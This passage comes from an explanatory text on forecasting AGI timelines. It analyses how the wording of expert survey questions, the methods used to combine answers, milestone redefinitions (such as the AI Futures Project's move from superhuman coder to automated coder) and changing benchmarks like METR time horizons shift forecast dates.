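The gap between the two milestones also depends on how people reach the easier one. If the laboratory robot succeeds because its builders programmed every movement for that one kitchen, its success may not bring the harder milestone any closer, and the forecaster should lengthen the gap. Similarly, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied largely on searching enormous numbers of positions, which helps little with most of the other tasks AGI would have to perform.

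## Expert surveys that word the AI milestone in different ways

AI researchers give much later dates for human-level AI when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. In the latest wave of the longest-running survey series, their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about all occupations, the chance did not reach 50% until 2098.

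AI Impacts put these questions to researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The team emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals that supplied the addresses.

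AI Impacts calls the milestone about tasks "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and the one about occupations "full automation of labor" (FAOL). The table shows the date at which the forecast probability of each milestone reached 50% in each of the four waves. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Wave | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
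|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The wording even affects which way opinion seems to be moving. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for HLMI came one year closer, while the date for FAOL moved 28 years further away.

Asking the same people twice made much less difference. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the researchers surveyed in 2016. Their combined date for HLMI moved 14 years, from 2062 to 2076.

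Even the newest answers are two years old, so none of these dates is a good guide to what researchers think now. They are still evidence of how much a forecast depends on the question.

### How the 2023 survey worked

The 2023 wave is the best documented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers surveyed that October. All had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% of those invited responded.

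The team defined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It defined FAOL as the point when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both definitions, the team told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

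Respondents were randomly assigned a question, and 1,714 answered the HLMI question while 774 answered the FAOL question. A difference in opinion between the two groups is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap between their answers.

The team also randomised the question format. Half the respondents estimated in how many years the milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities format). The others estimated its probability within 10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI, or 10, 20 and 50 years for FAOL (the fixed-years format). Each person kept the same format throughout. Grace (2025) says in *FAQ*, a guide to the survey's methods, that this was meant to reduce confusion.

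Either way, each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team used three steps to turn these pairs into a single date for each milestone.

1. They fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three answers. This is a smooth curve controlled by two numbers, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches over time.
2. For every future year, they averaged the probabilities on all the curves.
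3. They read off the year in which this average reached 50%.

Suppose one person gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve that passes through 50% at 20 years can fit the other two answers closely, reaching 10% at 4.9 years and 90% at 53. Unlike the beta-geometric model, a gamma curve can also describe a yearly chance of arrival that rises over time.

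In the combined forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. FAOL had a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date was 24 years after the survey for HLMI and 93 years after it for FAOL.

If we treat the survey date as the start date and assume one virtual success, the conversion formula gives first-trial probabilities of 1/25 for HLMI and 1/94 for FAOL. The HLMI answer doesn't fit a model that counts failures from 1956. After 67 years of failure, such a model puts even odds of success at least another 67 years away, however high its first-trial probability. The researchers had evidence of progress that the person in Davidson's thought experiment lacked.

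### Whether one milestone entails the other

Read literally, HLMI entails FAOL. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, they can do all the tasks that make up any occupation. The reverse doesn't have to hold, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. HLMI is therefore the harder milestone, and by the nesting rule it should never be more likely than FAOL by the same date. But respondents judged HLMI more likely.

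Small differences between the definitions make this more puzzling. FAOL requires only that people could build the machines, while HLMI requires that machines can do the tasks, so a very literal reader would have another reason to expect FAOL first.

Grace and colleagues are slightly more cautious about the logic. They note that an occupation could be a complex task, a collection of tasks, or something closely connected with a task, so reaching HLMI either implies FAOL or suggests that it is close. The HLMI definition covers every task, including parts of an occupation that might not seem like tasks, such as a manager noticing what needs doing and keeping a team working together for years.

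The nesting rule applies to one person's beliefs, and different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. But if every researcher would have given HLMI no more probability than FAOL for each year, the averages of two random groups should show the same order, apart from sampling error. The 69-year gap therefore means that many researchers either did not read the questions literally or would have broken the rule if asked both.

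Other nested questions in the same survey produced much closer answers. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Others estimated the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI systems, which is only one of the ways it could happen. In the first group, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the second. The percentage was again higher for the narrower event, but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

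### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say they do not know what causes the gap. Their January preprint lists several possibilities, and other answers from the survey help to test some of them.

Only the HLMI questions included an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who feared a war or a collapse of research might therefore have given a later date for FAOL.

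For the instruction to explain the whole gap, researchers would have had to consider such a disruption very likely. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the original analysis and found that the FAOL curve reached 20% only in 2051, when the HLMI curve was already above 50%. If FAOL is at least as easy as HLMI, its chance by 2051 without a disruption must also be at least 50%. The overall chance can be as low as 20% only if the chance of avoiding a disruption is at most 40%, so researchers would have had to give at least a 60% chance to a disruption before mid-century that was serious enough to hold back automation. The instruction might account for part of the gap, but probably not most of it.

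The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimated when machines could do the work of a truck driver, a surgeon, a retail salesperson and an AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable and estimated when that would happen. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), health care (56), management (49) and the arts, sport and media (39).

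Unlike the HLMI group, these respondents had already named the occupation they thought hardest to automate and estimated when it would be automated before they answered the FAOL question. Naming that occupation might lower a forecast in the same way as listing ways to fail does.

The answers about single tasks support this explanation. Researchers gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27. But the 50% date for machines outperforming people at every task was 24 years away. HLMI does not strictly require solving a Millennium Prize problem, because machines could surpass mathematicians without solving a problem that none of them had solved. Still, it is odd to expect machines to surpass people at everything three years before they solve one. Many respondents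 to the HLMI question had probably not considered the hardest tasks one by one.

Respondents may also have pictured different kinds of work. When Grace and colleagues tested the questions by asking people to think aloud, they got the impression that some might include physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. The name "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) may encourage this because it suggests intellectual work. But the definition includes physical work too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the results, stresses that HLMI covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones, which makes it a very high bar.

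Physical work alone doesn't seem to explain the 69-year gap. Researchers gave a 50% chance that a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. Some occupations involve much harder physical work, but this forecast doesn't suggest that researchers thought capable robots were a century away.

The preprint also suggests that some people read FAOL as the actual replacement of workers, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. The mistake would be easy to make, because "automation" usually describes something that has happened in workplaces. It could easily add decades to a forecast, since in Davidson's list of achievements computers took 70 years to spread and steam engines 148.

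Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes. Such an experiment could ask half of an FAOL group for the overall date before asking about single occupations, and give some of them the instruction about scientific disruption. The answers about tasks suggest that the lack of hard examples in the HLMI question is an important cause, and respondents confusing feasibility with adoption could account for much of the rest.

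A third way of asking gave a result close to the HLMI forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate without acceleration gave a median of 19 more years. This measures progress in one area at a time, so it cannot show which of the two dates was better. But it suggests that the distant FAOL date does not come from a belief that AI research was moving slowly.

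### The effect of asking for years or probabilities

The choice between fixed years and fixed probabilities had a separate effect. For HLMI, the combined curve reached 50% after 34 years among respondents given fixed-years questions, and after 17 years among those given fixed-probabilities questions. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

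Adamczewski also published the answers as people gave them, before any curve fitting. The table shows the median answer to each question.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until 10% likely | 5 | 40 |
| Years until 50% likely | 20 | 70 |
| Years until 90% likely | 50 | 100 |
| Probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Probability within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
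| Probability within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

For HLMI, switching to fixed years doubles the forecast waiting time, from 5 to 10 years for a 10% chance and from 20 to 40 years for a 50% chance. For FAOL, the two formats can be compared directly only at a 10% chance, where the wait rises from 40 to 50 years.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL appears within each question format, so it cannot result from mixing the formats. Among people who named dates, changing the milestone from HLMI to FAOL moved the median date for a 50% chance from 20 years away to 70. Among people who named probabilities, it reduced the median chance within 20 years from 30% to 2%. With one virtual success and the survey date as the start, this reduction lowers the first-trial probability from 1/48 to 1/981.

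The FAOL medians also follow a pattern that the beta-geometric model cannot produce. If the yearly chance were constant, a 10% chance within 40 years would allow at most a 17% chance within 70, but the median answer was 50%. Researchers apparently expected full automation to remain unlikely for decades and then become much more likely.

The question format has the same effect on forecasts for single occupations. Respondents who were asked for the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among others who were asked for the year in which that probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

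Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate and give the two equal weight. Laboratory comparisons slightly favour asking about fixed values, but they mostly concern quantities much easier to judge than the date of a technology nobody has built. Some respondents gave enormous numbers in answer to fixed-probabilities questions, perhaps because they thought the milestone would never happen. The mean answer for when FAOL would be 50% likely was 784,000 years.

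Grace and colleagues see such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. If a seemingly unimportant change in a question changes the answers a lot, even the average answer to one version is a poor guide. They mention a more extreme case from a study of existential risk, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates had seen example odds of rare events.

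### Fitting and combining the answers

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through all three of a person's answers. Suppose someone gives the median FAOL answers of a 10% chance within 40 years, 50% within 70 and 90% within 100. A gamma curve that reaches 10% after about 41 years and 50% after 70 does not reach 90% until about 110.

Adamczewski found much worse cases. When the curve could not match all three answers, it sometimes matched two and was far from the third. One person gave a milestone a 90% chance of being reached within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. That probability is only ten percentage points higher, but the odds are 777 times higher. The original method measured errors in percentage points, so it counted this as a modest error. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fitted curves were extremely poor.

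Adamczewski instead uses a flexible curve that passes exactly through all three answers. It describes individual forecasts much better but barely changes the combined forecast, probably because most of the gamma curves were acceptable.

How the analyst combines the curves matters more. Grace and colleagues took the mean probability for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose three researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by an early date at 2%, 5% and 60%, and by a later date at 30%, 95% and 99%. The mean rises from 22% to 75%, and the median from 5% to 95%. The median starts lower and ends higher because a single outlying answer affects it less. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four single occupations.

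The difference is greatest for FAOL because researchers were so divided. By 2080 or 2100, their individual curves form one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average reaches 50% in the early twenty-second century because the two clusters roughly balance, though few researchers put the chance near 50%.

Averaging dates instead of probabilities does not work, since it gives a mean of 784,000 years. Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence. It combines forecasts of 1% and 10% into 3.2%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 10% into 1.0%, while the ordinary mean is about 5% in both cases. But many of the survey curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such forecast can determine the geometric mean. Adamczewski therefore chose the median, but had very low confidence that it improved on the mean.

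The most consequential change was to combine the two milestones. Adamczewski treated HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and gave them equal weight. Fewer people had answered about FAOL, so equal weighting required resampling the FAOL answers to match the number of HLMI answers.

| Analysis | 20% likely | 50% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
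| FAOL, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both milestones, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Adamczewski's rerun gives 2110 for even odds of FAOL, while the published paper gives 2116.)

The next table separates the effects of the three choices.

| Choice | Effect on the date for even odds | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible curves instead of gamma curves | Hardly any | Individual curves match the answers |
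| Median instead of mean | Small within each milestone | Later 20% dates and earlier 80% dates |
| Combining HLMI and FAOL | From 2047 to 2073 | One headline date instead of two |

The move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes almost entirely from adding the occupation answers. Using the median mainly affects the later part of the forecast. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, seven years before the original HLMI forecast does, even though half its weight comes from people who gave much later dates.

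Adamczewski combined the milestones because readers tend to remember only one number, and usually the earlier one. Of the 20 works citing the 2023 survey on the first two pages of Google Scholar results, seven reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, likewise gives the HLMI date, 2047, as a key finding and brings up full automation when discussing the limitations of surveys.

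The objection is that 2073 is not a forecast for either milestone. If HLMI entails FAOL, a date between the two hides that the answers are in the wrong order. Adamczewski replies that Grace and colleagues already combine fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differ greatly, so anyone who rejects combining on principle should report four dates. That is a fair criticism of the headline figures, but the two formats concern the same milestone, while it is uncertain whether respondents thought HLMI and FAOL were the same. A forecaster who wants a fixed-period probability for a particular milestone should use the answers to the matching definition and show the answers to the other wording as a measure of uncertainty.

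A single date also hides how much researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents gave full automation between a 1% and a 60% chance by 2048, and between a 25% and a 100% chance by 2103. Some of that spread comes from which question each person was asked. Adamczewski notes that one could describe expert opinion on the subject as undefined or unstable instead of divided.

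The narrow band around the average in the original charts was a 95% confidence interval for the average, though some readers may have mistaken it for the range of opinion. It narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost the whole chart.

### A question about scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute took a different approach with a panel that it surveys every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its first main report, covers computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would eventually say that each scenario was closest to the real state of AI.

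The report originally presented the answers as probabilities. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) wrote in a blog summary of the results that the average expert saw "only a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. Readers of *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post announcing the panel, objected that nobody had been asked for that probability. One of them, who writes as titotal, later published a full explanation of the error.

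The institute accepted the criticism and changed the report and the post. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The share of the panel expected to choose a scenario can differ considerably from the probability of that scenario. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 58% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and nobody to choose it otherwise. The expected share is 0.4 × 58%, or 23%. A second expert is sure that progress will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios and that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid one. Both experts answer 23%, but the second thinks there is almost no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The expected share equals the probability only if the whole panel will agree whatever happens.

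Because of the phrase "most closely", panellists will have to choose the nearest of three descriptions, even if some of its claims turn out to be false. A high share for the rapid scenario would therefore not mean that everything in it had come true. Partition dependence may also have pulled the answers towards a third for each scenario.

The institute had good reason not to ask directly whether a scenario would happen, because each scenario combines many claims and judges might never agree on whether enough of them had come true. A future vote by a panel gives a clear result, but the forecaster then has to predict the panel's opinions as well as the progress of AI.

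Other questions to the panel were about events that outsiders can check, such as whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The quarter of experts with the highest forecasts gave this an 81% chance, and the quarter with the lowest gave it 30%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys include a milestone that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, can measure. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when respondents expected an AI model to succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median year by which they saw a 50% chance of this was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The medians differed by up to nine years even though all three groups answered the same question about the same test.

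## Revising a published forecast when its milestone is redefined

Forecasters often change a milestone's definition and its forecast date in the same announcement. Readers then can't tell how much of the change in date comes from new evidence and how much from the new definition. If the new definition is easier to meet, even an unchanged date may hide a long delay.

### Splitting a revision into two parts

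One extra forecast, for the old milestone with the new evidence, is enough to separate the two effects.

1. Start from the published date for the old milestone.
2. Forecast the old milestone again with the new evidence. The difference between the two dates is the effect of the evidence.
3. Forecast the new milestone with the same new evidence. The difference between this date and the one from step 2 is the effect of the wording.
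4. Report the two differences separately.

Suppose a forecaster is predicting when an electric airliner will fly 1,600 km. In January 2025 the record is 100 km, and the forecaster expects it to double every four years. The milestone is four doublings away, so the forecast is 2041. By January 2027 the record has reached 200 km, and the forecaster now expects it to double every two years. The forecaster also decides that 800 km is enough for such an aircraft to be useful, and announces a new date of 2031.

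| | 1,600 km | 800 km |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in 2025 | 2041 | 2037 |
| Evidence in 2027 | 2033 | 2031 |

The date has moved ten years earlier. The steps above applied the evidence first, which attributes eight of those years to the evidence (2041 to 2033) and two to the wording (2033 to 2031). A forecaster who changed the wording first would attribute four years to the wording (2041 to 2037) and six to the evidence (2037 to 2031).

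Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new definition removes the doubling from 800 to 1,600 km, which takes four years at the old rate and two at the new one. The simplest solution is to publish all four dates. A forecaster who needs a single split can average the results from the two orders, which here attributes seven years of the change to the evidence and three to the wording.

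New evidence and a new definition can each change a forecast. The order in which they are applied doesn't affect how much of the change is due to each if the evidence moves the forecasts for the old and new milestones by the same number of years. This happens with medians in the beta-geometric model with one virtual success. Suppose a milestone has a β of 300 and a start date of 1956, 64 years of failure follow, and a harder definition raises β to 600. The median date moves from 2256 to 2684. The failures account for 128 of those years and the new definition for 300, in either order.

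The same revision lowers the chance of success in the next 16 years from 5.1% to 2.4%, and how much of that drop is due to the wording does depend on the order of the changes. The wording accounts for about 1.9 percentage points if the forecaster adds the failures first, and about 2.5 if the wording changes first.

Many revisions also use a new model, which can change the forecast separately from the new data and the milestone's new wording. The forecaster can isolate the model's effect by making one more forecast for the old milestone, using the new data and the old model.

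### From "AI 2027" to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has published enough detail for readers to split one of its revisions this way. In April 2025 it released "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research by 2027.

The main milestone in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* was the superhuman coder, defined as a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, "while being much faster and cheaper". The detailed definition required that the company could use only 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI coders as it had human ones, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

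In December 2025 the group released a new model with a new main milestone, the automated coder. This is a system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. It can also use 5% of the computing power, but it only has to match what the human coders would produce without AI.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) included the extra forecast that the procedure requires. With the median settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicted the same milestone in December 2031. The announcement listed the reasons for the later date.

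| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the milestone | About 2 years |
| New estimates of other parameters | About 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

Slower-than-expected progress on a coding test accounts for only 0.6 years of the five-year delay. Most of the delay came from changes to the model. The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that software improvements do not get harder to find. The old model also had a bug that exaggerated how much early AI coders would speed up research.

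*AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a Japanese trade-press article by 一色 (Isshiki) from January 2026, reports that the new model's default settings gave May 2031 for the automated coder. These were also Lifland's settings, so the easier definition moved the date roughly seven months earlier, from December to May 2031. The main date moved from January 2027 to May 2031, a delay of four years and four months. Without the easier definition, the delay would have been almost five years.

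How much a redefinition changes a forecast depends on how hard the forecaster thinks the dropped requirements were to meet. *Timelines Forecast* allowed 4.3 months for making the AI coders cheap and fast enough. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, a critique, estimated 14.7 months, mainly because it forecast a slower fall in costs. Relaxing those requirements would therefore change the critique's forecast more.

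HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026), a Romanian article that followed The Guardian's coverage, reported that the forecast date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that The Guardian and other newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a result based on median settings in the new one, and had attributed Lifland's settings to Kokotajlo.

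The most likely year can come long before the median. In the beta-geometric model, it is always the first year, even if the median is 300 years away. Kokotajlo's own median for the coding milestone moved later by less than two years, from 2028 to late 2029, although the milestone had also become easier.

### The forecasts of 2026

The next table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's personal forecasts, which adjust for things the models leave out. The last column is for "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

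| Edition | Main milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | TED-AI medians (Kokotajlo, Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | 2028, 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030, January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 | Each about 1.5 years earlier |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

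AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) kept the automated coder as its milestone, so a new definition cannot explain why the dates forecast in April were earlier than before. The group cited faster progress in coding, but it had also changed how it measured that progress.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their dates only slightly earlier in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they clarified what the dates meant. From then on, the forecasts assumed that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. The group had not previously made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of the forecasters had already been assuming that governments would not.

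Whether a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI development can matter as much as how it defines the milestone. Suppose a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date if nobody slows development, and no chance if somebody does. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall probability is 35%. A forecaster could therefore raise a published forecast from 35% to 50% by adding the assumption of no slowdown, without learning anything new about AI.

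*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the November edition (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), led with another milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company reaches this milestone, roughly, when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters now expected it in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

This milestone is harder than the automated coder, because the December model requires a superhuman AI researcher to be able to automate coding too. The new wording could therefore only make the date later, so the evidence must have moved the forecast by more than the table suggests. Forecasts for the same milestone confirm this. In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median was about 2030, according to a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly,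 There's No Time*. By November, Lifland's median had moved to 2027.

The biggest reason for the change was METR's investigation of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of reaching a figure that high by November 2026 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model.

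Lifland and colleagues then forecast the superhuman AI researcher with several methods. Their full model, restricted to simulations that matched the figure of 1.7, gave a median of February 2027. They got mid-2028 by extending the trend in how much AI workers said they gained from AI. Both forecasts were for the same milestone, so the difference of more than a year comes entirely from the methods and their data.

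Other forecasters accept much of the same evidence but are less confident. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also lists several events that people may mean when they discuss AI "timelines", including the arrival of a particular capability, the point of no return and a visible takeover by AI.

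The AI Futures Project's clarification traces Kokotajlo's median for AGI back to 2018, but it mixes forecasts of different events. The early 2020 median of 2050 is inferred from a 40% chance of "HLMI" by 2040. The November 2020 median of 2030 comes from a remark that the "point of no return" had about a 50% chance of arriving by then. Some of the apparent 20-year drop within one year may come from the change of event.

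A milestone's definition can change while its name stays the same. "AI 2027" originally required its superhuman AI researcher to match a company's best researchers as if there were 30 times as many of them, each working 30 times as fast. Since December 2025, the AI has only had to match the best researchers.

The descriptions of TED-AI also vary: the detailed definition from December 2025 requires a system that could automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months of preparation, while the November 2026 summary describes AI that can automate all white-collar work. Someone who took the summary literally would have reason to give a lower probability than 35–65%.

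### When the measuring instrument changes

Forecasters usually cannot measure progress towards a milestone directly, so they extend the trend in some measurement to the level they think corresponds to the milestone. Revising the measurement can move the forecast date even if neither the AI systems nor the milestone's definition has changed.

The AI Futures Project's main measurement was METR's time horizon. This is how long a task can take a human and still be completed by an AI with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%. This measurement depends on which tasks METR includes.

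In April 2026 the group switched to version 1.1 of the measure, which uses a revised set of tasks and shows a faster trend than version 1.0. Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland reduced his to 4.5. Both cited the new version as one reason, along with results from new models and further analysis of existing data.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought AI would need to count as an automated coder, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had impressed him. The written definition of the automated coder stayed the same.

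To show how much such changes can matter, the table gives the time until the horizon reaches the required level. This simplified calculation assumes that the horizon is now one hour, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant.

| Doubling time | Three years required | One year required |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 69 months | 60 months |
| 4 months | 50 months | 44 months |

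Together, the two changes bring the date forward by 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for six of those months if the doubling time changes first, and nine if the requirement changes first. Kokotajlo's actual forecast moved by only about a year and a half. His model is more complicated and allows the horizon to grow faster than exponentially.

The procedure for splitting a revision also works here. To find the effect of the new tasks, a forecaster can score the same AI models on both versions and extend each trend to the same level. Any difference between the two dates comes from the tasks. The forecaster can then add the new models to one version to find the effect of the new evidence.

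The choice of tasks could change the forecast even more than these revisions. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. The horizon is two or three times shorter on randomly selected work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 20-fold difference shifts the forecast date by about 17 months, and a two- or threefold difference shifts it by four to six months.

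Forecasters could remove part of this difference by adjusting the required level for each set of tasks, but they would have to know how to adjust it. Redwood Research had expected a factor of only about four for the easily checked tasks.

The growth rates may also differ. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of real work. He reports that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend predicted. A slower trend disrupts a forecast more than a lower starting point does, because the delay it causes grows with the distance to the milestone.

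METR's study of Anthropic has a similar weakness. It used an index that combines scores from many tests, so the result depends on how hard METR judged each test to be. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's main estimate was that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, but other assumptions about difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure is 1.1, the strongest reason for the November forecasts would mostly disappear.

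The AI Futures Project acknowledged the problems with time horizons in its August edition. It is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Kokotajlo had earlier wondered whether the required horizon was one month or 100 years. With a doubling time of four months, going from the first to the second would take almost three and a half years.

The August edition therefore added two other measurements, the revenue of the leading AI company and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months at that rate and gives a date of about May 2028. The required uplift was 32 in the group's full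 model, but using that figure adds less than four months.

Uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon. Surveys of Anthropic employees suggested it rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the first figure was a median among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey. The AI Futures Project thinks employees probably overestimate their uplift, although a constant bias would not explain such rapid growth.

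The three measurements gave similar dates for an automated coder. This made the group more confident, though it acknowledged that its members might have chosen their inputs with the expected answer in mind.

### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has asked people to predict when two versions of AGI will be reached. The easier version, "weakly general" AI, requires a single system to meet four criteria.

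- It passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human, of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- It scores at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of whether it can work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- It does as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American school exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
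- It learns to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explores all 24 rooms.

The harder question is about the first "general AI system". Its requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, controlling a robot that assembles a complicated model car, and scoring highly on tests of knowledge and programming.

The median forecast for the easier milestone was 18 October 2025 when Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened for betting. One trader bet against it because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single system. For the harder milestone, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* quotes an undated forecast range of 2026 to 2047. The difference between these forecasts is not a reliable estimate of the gap between the milestones, because forecasters may have had different evidence when they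 made them.

Whether AI has met the easier criteria is open to dispute. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, argued in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the exam, but the question requires a single system. The limit on SAT exams in the training data is also hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet.

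The Turing test criterion also has a problem, because it refers to the Loebner Prize silver medal. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". Someone still has to judge which test would have been good enough to win the medal.

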